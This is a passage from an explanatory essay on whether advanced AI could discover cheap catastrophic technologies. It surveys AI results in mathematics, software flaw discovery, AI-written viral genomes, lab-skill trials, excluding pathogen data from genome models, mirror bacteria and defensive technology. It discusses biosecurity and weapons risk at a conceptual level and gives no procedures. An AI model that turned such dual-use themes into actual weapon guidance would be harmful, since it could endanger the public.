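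Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the other two forecasts less than the table suggests, because they are mostly predicting when society will change rather than when discoveries will happen. Slow adoption is much less reassuring about weapons than about the economy. Thousands of companies have to adopt a useful machine before it changes the economy, but only one group would need to adopt a recipe for ruin. Defences such as vaccines or safer buildings do need wide adoption, so the gap between a new weapon and the defence against it could grow if discovery became very fast while institutions stayed slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about real-world trials is more relevant to discovery, and it applies to any weapon that its makers would have to test.

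### The missing half of the debate

All of these forecasts concern progress in general, or in a whole field. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Epoch AI has itself forecast economic growth, but it now warns that we may learn little from such figures about the technologies that matter most. Even if we knew that world output would rise a hundredfold, we would not know whether anyone could build a dangerous molecular machine.

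Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they work and what equipment they can use.
3. Estimate how long these systems would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

People can then vary the assumptions and see how the answer changes. The article suggests that analysts start with something weaker than a superintelligence, in reply to the objection that nobody can model one. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If the weaker systems probably couldn't, people can debate what extra ability would be needed.

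Engineers have occasionally made this kind of estimate well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. The writer Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communications satellites about 19 years before one existed. Epoch AI admits that it chose these successes to make its point and that a full list of attempts might look much worse. Drexler's molecular machines also belong on that list, and after more than thirty years nobody knows whether to count them as a success or a failure.

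In July 2026 Epoch AI could think of only one person who had publicly done such an analysis with explicit assumptions about AI. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks. His study was about energy, and Epoch AI gave no example for a hazard. The arguments about molecular machines on LessWrong address some of the same questions, but none includes a calculation of how long the work would take with a given number of AI systems and given equipment.

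The method would be awkward to apply to a weapon, because the estimate is only as good as the engineering plan behind it, and nobody could safely publish a good plan. The method also can't cover recipes that nobody has imagined. For known hazards, a government could do the work in secret. The Livermore bomb-design exercise was close to Epoch AI's method, with human physicists in place of AI. The laboratory named a technology, fixed who would work on it and what they could read, and measured how long they took. The public saw a heavily censored version of the results about 36 years later.

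## What have AI systems discovered so far, including hazards?

By December 2026, AI systems had proved famous theorems and found large numbers of flaws in software, but there was no public report of one discovering a cheap, catastrophic technology. Their success varied greatly between fields, and the three barriers explain much of the variation. Mathematics is the simplest case because the intellectual barrier is almost the only one, since mathematicians need no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof.

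### Eighteen months in mathematics

In the spring of 2025, AI systems could improve only slightly on human work. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, and his colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 math problems. By late May it had slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23, matched them on 36 and fallen short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have reached any one of these results in a few months.

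A year later OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a flat pattern can be exactly one unit apart. The problem had been open for 80 years. In August the company published solutions to ten more problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison took this to be the cost of each solution, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without success (Willison, 2026). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had originally claimed that none of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade.

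Because companies choose which successes to announce, a fixed test gives a fairer measure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a set of 68 problems that Erdős posed or studied and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The systems could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers but could not use the internet. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent). The reported total across all attempts, including some outside these limits, was five problems solved.

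By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved. Epoch AI counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but it credits a single OpenAI release with solving many of them. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That is about one publishable group of results for every eleven problems, so the model still failed much more often than it succeeded.

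The manuscripts varied in reliability. The day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. A company representative said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings.

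One manuscript, produced with help from an AI system, claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of computation. If the proof holds, then for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find even an approximate answer beyond a certain accuracy. This limit would also apply to later AI systems. Like other results of this kind, however, it would concern the worst cases, which designers can often avoid.

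### Fluids and prime numbers

On 8 September, a month before the big release, OpenAI made its most famous claim, that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, for example by predicting that a smoothly moving fluid will reach infinite speed. OpenAI announced that they can. It had used an internal model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, and the model needed another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. If every agent worked the whole time, they did about a century of continuous work in less than four days.

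People had already done much of the groundwork. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach the model used. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on the same problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method after hearing of their progress. Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million for each of these problems.

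Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem "has apparently been settled", and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. Mathematicians interviewed by NPR also believed the proof was correct. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked it by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

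Neither result provides a way to make water explode. The equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, but real water consists of molecules, so the equations stop describing it accurately before any speed becomes infinite.

The Riemann hypothesis was solved next. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the zeros of a certain function, the inputs for which it gives zero, determine how far the number of primes strays from a standard estimate. He proposed that, except for some simple zeros, the first part of each of these inputs (its "real part") is exactly one-half. OpenAI's October release included a weaker version, that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8.

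There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the full hypothesis would keep the error in the estimate to roughly 10¹², and the weaker version would keep it to roughly 10²¹. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł still called the implications "staggering", because most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

How the model reached this result is more relevant to hazards than the result itself. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof linked old ideas that nobody had connected and needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected that such a proof would. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that a superintelligence might find answers hidden in what people have already published, and this proof is a clear example of such an answer. But a mathematics paper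 contains nearly everything a reader needs to use it, which is seldom true of papers in experimental science.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He had chosen the approach, but Claude then "far outpaced" him, according to his account in the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which software can check every logical step.

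The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where experts had already vetted the wording. Several proof checkers written by different programmers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

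Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

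The proof is strong evidence that the intellectual barrier can fall much faster than experts expect, but weaker evidence that AI reasoning is now far beyond human ability. On the day of the announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without any AI, which mathematicians were still checking. If that proof is right, one person proved the same result at about the same time. Understanding AI also points out that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

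The practical effect on security is probably small too. Prime numbers are important in encryption, but proving the hypothesis doesn't give anyone a fast way to factor large numbers. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades and had confirmed it for trillions of zeros, so anyone looking for such a method could already have assumed it was true.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians were unhappy with these results because they learned so little from them. The Navier–Stokes manuscript is 166 dense pages long. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that it was "not written for humans", though he thought a thorough rewrite could make it useful. Alpöge has said he is not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award him the prize. Its president said the prize's rules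 date from "a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight they can share. By that definition, an argument that only a machine can follow isn't a proof. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but a recipe for a dangerous technology works whether or not the person following it understands why. BASF's catalyst, for example, made ammonia long before chemists could explain it.

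Discoveries could be more dangerous if people don't understand them, because people might adopt a useful process without noticing a harmful side effect, as they did with CFCs. The proof checker Lean can't detect such side effects, because it can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its premises.

### Flaws in software

Software resembles mathematics in two ways. First, people wrote the rules, so nothing about how a program works is hidden the way facts about the human body are. Second, testing is easy, because a researcher can copy a program, run it thousands of times in private and often tell within seconds whether it has behaved incorrectly. The resource barrier is also low, since most of the work needs only computers.

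AI systems now regularly find software flaws that nobody knew about. In August 2025 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, finished a two-year contest for systems that find and repair security flaws. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and 18 real ones that the organisers hadn't known about. The average task cost about $152.

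In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, and first gave it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix the flaws. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed at the time of the announcement. That was a good reason to keep the details secret, but the secrecy meant that outsiders couldn't check most of the claim.

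The same model later found weaknesses in cryptography. Willison says Anthropic spent $100,000 on this work and told the model to ignore easy targets. This is the closest an AI system has come so far to finding a hazard by reasoning, because cryptography seemed to be the field where reasoning alone was most likely to uncover something harmful.

Not every flaw reported with the help of AI is real. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. In January 2026 he stopped paying for reports of security flaws in curl because people were submitting so many false ones written with AI. A few months earlier, he had praised a researcher who used AI tools to find dozens of real mistakes in the program. The accuracy of the reports depended largely on whether anyone had checked the AI's output before submitting it.

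Software is an imperfect guide to other hazards. Almost every large program contains mistakes, so someone who searches one for flaws knows there are probably some to find. Nobody knows this about recipes for ruin, so a system as good at biology as Mythos Preview is at software might search for one and find nothing because none exists.

People can also repair software quickly. Once programmers understand a flaw, they can send a correction to millions of computers within days, although many owners are slow to install it. The closest equivalent for the human immune system is a vaccine, which has to be manufactured and given to each person. In Bostrom's terms, a software vulnerability can close soon after it opens, whereas a biological one might stay open for years. Rapid discovery is therefore less dangerous in software than it would be elsewhere.

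### Research on AI itself

AI research also consists mostly of running programs, but AI systems have done less well at it when the questions are open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

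Two papers are too few to measure a success rate. The judges were assessing rival answers to their own questions, which may have made them harsh, but they were also the people best placed to spot a weak argument. The agents seem to have struggled with research judgement rather than programming. Mathematicians can use Lean to check whether a proof is valid, but no program can yet check whether an experiment was the right one to run or whether its result supports the conclusion.

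Anyone looking for a new technology needs similar judgement, because there are too many possible directions to try and most experiments are a waste of time. A system that needs a person to choose its questions could still be very dangerous if a good scientist used it. It would be less useful to Nielsen's teenager, who wouldn't know which questions to ask.

### Results from laboratories

In the natural sciences, it is often hard to tell what an AI system discovered. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, a set of proteins that work together to carry out chemical reactions in a cell. *The New York Times* reported that a group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something important. But if it had four years of the group's results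 to work from, it started close to the answer, and its success is weak evidence of how it would do without them.

A similar question arose in 2025 over Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how some genetic elements spread between bacteria. In two days, the system proposed the explanation they had reached but not yet published. But it had access to a 2023 paper by the team that contained an important part of the answer. Combining published findings may be the ability that matters most for hazards, but it is different from making those findings in the first place.

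Automated laboratories deal with the experimental barrier more directly. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots. They gave it the task of lowering the cost of a standard way of making proteins without living cells. The model chose mixtures of ingredients to test, then used the results to choose the next ones. The companies said that after six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost by 40 per cent.

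Mittasch's team needed about 6,500 tests to find a catalyst for ammonia, and GPT-5 and the robots did nearly as many in an average round. This is a large gain in speed but little evidence that AI needs fewer experiments, because the model relied on having so many. The task also suited the model unusually well, because the ingredients were known, the result was a single number, and any improvement counted as success.

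Results from robotic laboratories also need careful checking. In 2023, researchers at an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made dozens of new materials. Other chemists examined the measurements and argued in 2024 that it hadn't discovered any, because software had misread some of the results and some of the materials were already known. Experts can take months to settle such a dispute, whereas Lean's checkers needed a day for 17 million lines.

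In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and their colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The models' developers had trained them on a large collection of natural DNA but left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. The researchers tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which differed considerably from any known natural virus.

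The models learned patterns from examples that evolution had already tested, as AlphaFold did with protein shapes, and the researchers guided them towards a well-studied kind of virus. Nobody could have calculated these genomes from the laws of physics. About one in 19 of the designs worked, and only laboratory experiments could show which. That success rate is far higher than the share of random DNA sequences that would work, which is effectively zero. The models therefore reduced the experiments needed from an impossible number to a few weeks' work.

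These viruses are among the smallest and simplest known, and a harmless virus that infects bacteria is very far from a technology that could cause a catastrophe. But the experiment weakens the reassuring argument that living things are too complicated to design without understanding them, because nobody fully understands how the new genomes work, including the people who made them.

### Known weapons and new ones

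AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a team with expert support create novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19.

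A model can reach CB-1 without discovering anything, by explaining existing knowledge well and helping a beginner correct mistakes. This would let more people do what experts can already do, which is a serious danger but a different one from discovering something that no expert knows. CB-2 is the threshold that concerns discovery. A weapon that crossed it might still take a skilled team and a good laboratory to make, so it would not necessarily be a recipe for ruin.

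When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic made this assessment itself and has a commercial interest in the result. The CB-1 judgement may overstate the danger, because a company can treat a model as having reached a threshold as a precaution, without proving that it has. It is harder to be sure that the model had not reached CB-2, because nobody can responsibly ask a model for a new weapon and then build it to see whether it works. Testers have to rely on harmless tasks that call for similar skills and on the opinions of experts, who may not recognise a good idea that is unlike anything they have seen.

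The best-known case of AI proposing new hazards dates from 2022, when scientists at a small American drug company reported that a model they used to avoid toxic molecules could just as easily suggest them, including some that appeared to be new. Nobody made the molecules, so the predictions remain untested, and a molecule that looks toxic on a computer may be unstable or impractical to produce. Even a working poison would not multiply as a pathogen does. Policy writers often cite the case as proof that AI can invent chemical weapons, but it is better evidence of dual use, since the same knowledge can help people avoid toxic molecules or design them, than of any catastrophic discovery.

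### What the novice trial measured

Only one randomised trial, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, has tested whether AI helps beginners with relevant work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI systems. During the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that represent the skills needed to work with viruses.

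Of the trial participants who had AI, 5.2 per cent (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (five people) of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The largest difference was on a task that about 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the internet group completed, but even this difference could have been due to chance.

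So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out AI having doubled the completion rate or halved it. The result does show that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in one summer. It also fits the view that much practical skill isn't written down in a form AI can pass on. Later models may teach better, but no comparable trial has tested the models of 2026.

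The trial was also not designed to measure discovery. Every task followed a procedure that biologists already knew would work, so the participants never had to find out whether something was possible or choose between promising ideas. Teaching laboratory skills and having ideas that no biologist has had are separate abilities, and a model could have either one without the other.

A trial of discovery would also need different participants. It would have to recruit experts, because they could recognise and test a new idea. It would need a harmless problem that nobody had solved, and it might have to run for years. The 2025 trial suggests that even a recipe that reads simply could be hard for an untrained person to follow, which is reassuring. Recipes for ruin, which by definition need no special training, would therefore be rarer, but any that exist would be just as dangerous.

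### The value of a cheap check

AI systems have done best where they can test an idea quickly, cheaply and reliably, largely because such tests let a system succeed even when most of its attempts are wrong. Suppose a system has one chance in 1,000 of finding the right answer on each attempt. If each test costs one cent, it will spend an average of $10 on tests before it succeeds, compared with $1 million if each is a laboratory test that costs $1,000.

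Testing errors make the difference larger. If a laboratory test wrongly approves 1 per cent of bad ideas, 1,000 attempts will produce about ten false successes for each real one, and someone has to tell them apart. Lean's error rate is close to zero. A superintelligence would improve these odds by having better ideas. If one attempt in ten were right, finding a real success in the laboratory would cost about $10,000 instead of $1 million.

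This suggests that AI will find cheap, catastrophic technologies later than theorems, if at all. Weapons are unusually hard to check because a group can't safely test something that spreads by itself, and a large test of anything destructive would attract attention. But inventors can sometimes do without a full test. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first detonating one of that design, because physicists had measured its parts and were confident it would work.

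The difference between fields may also reflect where companies have put their effort. Models are easy to train on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a proof of a famous conjecture is excellent publicity. If companies built large automated laboratories and trained models on the results, AI progress in biology might catch up faster than the record so far suggests.

The lack of any public report that an AI system has discovered a new weapon is only weak evidence that none has done so. A laboratory would keep such a discovery secret whether it was acting responsibly or hoped to use the weapon. Anthropic withheld the details of most of the software flaws it found, and it would have far stronger reasons to keep a new weapon secret. The lack of reports is still some evidence, because secrets are hard to keep.

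Evidence from biology lags further behind current AI models than evidence from mathematics does. Mathematicians checked the Riemann proof within a day of its release. The novice trial began in June 2025, and its results appeared eight months later, after the companies had replaced the models it tested. On the same timetable, a trial starting in December 2026 would report in August 2027.

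## Can the dangerous knowledge be kept apart from the useful knowledge?

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities because they want to sell the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. If a superintelligence could find cures and better materials but never a weapon, it would matter much less whether recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen thinks nobody can keep useful and dangerous knowledge apart for long, because a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use".

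### Turning the dial the other way

Nielsen argues that researchers can't reliably make a drug safer until they know what causes its side effects, and that this knowledge also lets them make the side effects worse. He compares this kind of control to a dial, because someone who learns to turn it one way has usually learned to turn it the other way too. The drug company's model, which could either avoid toxic molecules or suggest them, is a close example.

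In a footnote, Nielsen admits that this is only a heuristic and doesn't directly apply to nuclear weapons. A bomb depends on the sudden change when a chain reaction starts to grow by itself, not on more or less of something people were already adjusting. He falls back on the more general claim that deep understanding gives people more control over matter, and that both good and bad applications draw on that control. He considers it an empirical question whether there are more good or bad applications in our universe, and thinks the two have been thoroughly mixed so far.

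Nuclear physics also shows that partial separation is possible. Power station engineers use much of the same physics as bomb designers, but ordinary reactor fuel isn't enriched enough to explode like a bomb. Governments could therefore let universities teach nuclear physics and concentrate on controlling uranium and plutonium. Controlling materials wouldn't work for a recipe for ruin, which by definition needs nothing that is hard to get.

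### Knowledge that has stayed mostly harmless

People are bad at predicting which knowledge will stay harmless. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. Encryption based on number theory now protects bank payments, but criminals also use it to lock their victims' files and demand a ransom. Satellite navigation, which needs corrections for relativity, guides ambulances and missiles.

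Some knowledge has stayed benign. In the 1960s doctors established that people with cholera absorb salt and water much better if they drink them with sugar. This treatment has saved tens of millions of lives, and it is hard to think of a harmful use for it. In principle the same knowledge could be used to make dehydration worse, but cholera already caused severe dehydration, so the discovery didn't add to anyone's power to do harm. Much of medicine is like this. For example, learning to repair an artery adds little to what people already know about cutting one.

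Cosmology is a different kind of exception, because astronomers have learned a great deal about how galaxies form without gaining any control over them.

Nielsen could reply that he means deep understanding, and that the cholera treatment is a single fact. But unless he can say how deep is deep enough, it is hard to know what evidence would count against his claim. The claim is most convincing for knowledge that gives people new control over something that can hurt them. Even then, a harmful use need not be catastrophic, as with ransom attacks, which do serious damage but don't threaten civilisation.

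### Leaving viruses out of a genome model

The developers of Evo 2 tried to separate the two kinds of knowledge by choosing its training data. Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, whose scientists also helped to design the new bacterial viruses. It learns by predicting the next letter in a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that it was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. To reduce the risk of misuse, the developers left out viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells.

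The omission clearly limited what the model could do with human viruses. The model treats real human viruses as biologically implausible, according to Nielsen. When the researchers prompted it for such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. It was also poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports a similar result for the protein model ESM3, which did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left out viral proteins.

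These results are also evidence about the experimental barrier. Training on trillions of DNA letters from other organisms did not enable Evo 2 to predict what human viruses are like. A superintelligence could probably infer more from the same data, but not facts that the data don't determine.

The developers warned that later training for specific tasks might get around the exclusion, and advised caution. They can't enforce this advice, because the model is openly available. Nielsen says the exclusion "isn't a serious approach to safety", and he expects companies and armed forces to build less restricted models whatever safeguards are possible in principle. He may be asking too much of the exclusion, since it may still stop a beginner even if skilled people can undo it. It would do little, though, against a system that could learn a new field in days.

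Leaving out the data also makes the model less useful. A model that knows little about human viruses can't help much with vaccines or with judging whether a new strain is dangerous. The developers gave up the useful knowledge about one group of viruses along with the harmful knowledge, rather than separating the two.

Other groups have separated dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge in different ways. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a new model trained on viruses, reports that the public AlphaFold 3 server doesn't offer predictions for certain viral proteins. The paper judges its own model to be low-risk, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in the training data infect humans. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting pathogen data into tiers of risk, so that institutions can protect the most worrying data and leave the rest open. This should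 work best for unpublished data.

Even defensive work can raise the same problem. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses Evo 2 to look for signs of biological danger in DNA from mixed samples. Because of the dual-use risk, its authors will share their code and data only with people who pass a review.

### The warning about mirror life

Biologists tried a different kind of separation with mirror life, by leaving just the mirror bacterium unbuilt. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life mostly uses one form of each. Its proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in its DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms.

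The laws that govern chemistry are almost perfectly symmetrical under reflection, so a complete mirror cell should work internally just as an ordinary one does. But immune systems detect and attack bacteria partly with molecules that fit the bacteria's own, and many of these wouldn't fit a mirror bacterium's. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have similar trouble infecting or eating it. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread through people, animals and plants without much resistance. Some scientists fear that this would drive many species extinct, according to Nielsen.

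In December 2024, 38 scientists explained the danger in *Science* and recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria. The group wrote that they had doubted the danger at first. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article so that other scientists could check their reasoning.

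The scientists had no mirror bacterium to test, so they reasoned from basic chemistry, what biologists know about immunity, and experiments on individual mirror molecules, which the body's enzymes break down poorly. One of the less certain points is whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food, since many ordinary nutrients would have the wrong handedness. They concluded that it probably could, but nobody knows how fast it would grow outside a laboratory.

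People used known science to identify mirror bacteria as a possible catastrophe before anyone could make them. They did this with human intelligence, so a superintelligence could presumably find other cases like it. But they didn't find a recipe for ruin, because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

Since then, scientists have held conferences on the subject in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror organisms. There is no public report of anyone making one, but that is weak evidence that the warning worked, because nobody was close to succeeding.

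Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because they last longer in the body, and the scientists who warned about mirror cells wanted research on these molecules to continue. Ting Zhu, a chemist who makes them at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fears about whole mirror organisms should not halt this work. Some intermediate steps would make mirror drugs cheaper but also make a mirror cell easier to build, so any limit will either block some useful research or allow some dangerous research.

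Even so, this separation gives up less of value than the one in Evo 2, because hardly anyone needs a whole mirror bacterium. It also depends on two favourable conditions: the scientists saw the danger years in advance, and few laboratories had the skills to go ahead anyway. If a superintelligence made discoveries much faster, people would have less time to notice a danger and agree to stop.

### Protective technologies first

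Bostrom proposes a more general approach, differential technological development, in which people slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. For example, he would speed up work on monitoring for disease outbreaks and avoid work on making uranium enrichment cheaper.

The idea is very old. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China during the Warring States period, may have been among the first to try something like it. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

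The principle can be useful even if people will eventually invent everything they can. Bostrom points out that the order of invention would still matter, and that even a defence that comes after the weapon is better early than late. His original urn metaphor doesn't allow for this, because it makes the colour of each ball a complete surprise. He suggests adding textures to the balls, which give some clue to their colour before anyone pulls them out. How useful the principle is for a superintelligence's discoveries depends a great deal on how good those clues are.

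Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, argues that the clues to whether a technology will be dangerous are often poor. A missile shield looks defensive, but it could make its owner more willing to strike first. Vaccines are about as defensive as a technology can be, but an army could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease. Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as protection against global warming, but Bostrom warns against forms that would let individuals change the climate on their own.

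Superintelligence is the most awkward case. When Bostrom introduced the principle in 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help people build defences against dangerous molecular machines. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today, but he now finds it plausible that people may need a superintelligence to develop protective technologies in time.

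These examples show that a technology's effect depends on who has it and when. The principle still has some use, since almost nobody disputes that fire-resistant buildings make people safer. But Bostrom himself says the principle doesn't solve the problem when a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or when attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

### Can defence keep up?

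Nielsen thinks that faster discovery would favour attackers, because defences that need coordination across society can develop only as fast as its institutions act. Anyone can start a fire with a match, but the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014.

More dangers are open at once if discovery speeds up more than defence does. The average number open is the rate at which people discover them multiplied by how long each takes to close. If people discover one serious danger every ten years and each takes five years to close, the average is 0.5. If discovery becomes ten times faster and defence doesn't change, the average rises to five. To bring it back to 0.5, people would have to close each danger in six months.

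People usually reply that a superintelligence would speed up defence as well. In the version Nielsen calls the best sceptical response to his concerns, societies have managed thousands of new technologies by letting people innovate and dealing with problems as they arise, and next time they would have superintelligent help. He also considers the argument that someone in 5000 BCE would probably have predicted ruin if told that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power, but people developed the rule of law and other institutions that helped prevent it. Nielsen replies that these institutions took time to develop, and that nobody should assume institutions will improve fast enough again.

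Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the most developed case for speeding up defence. His 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" calls this approach "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive or decentralised and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to build technologies such as better air filtering, early detection of diseases and more secure software. Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance, whereas Buterin hopes to protect people without giving any authority that much power.

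David Deutsch argues for optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He holds that disasters happen because people lack the knowledge to prevent them, and that open societies can stay ahead of their enemies because they create knowledge faster. On this view, slowing science would itself be dangerous. But being ahead on average isn't enough if a single failure could end civilisation, and knowing how to make a defence doesn't protect people until they have made it.

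The Covid-19 vaccines are evidence for both sides. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on about 10 January 2020. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its vaccine by 13 January, and the United States authorised it on 18 December. A system that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened those 11 months by about 1 per cent, because trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of them. But the design was quick because scientists had spent years studying related viruses, which is the kind of protection Deutsch has in mind.

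The most promising defences are those that work before anyone knows what the threat is. Clean indoor air, for example, would reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including new ones. Nielsen repeats an observation by the researcher Carl Shulman that a high-containment laboratory costs only a few times as much per square foot as property in San Francisco. This suggests that rich countries could afford to make ordinary buildings much safer if they had to.

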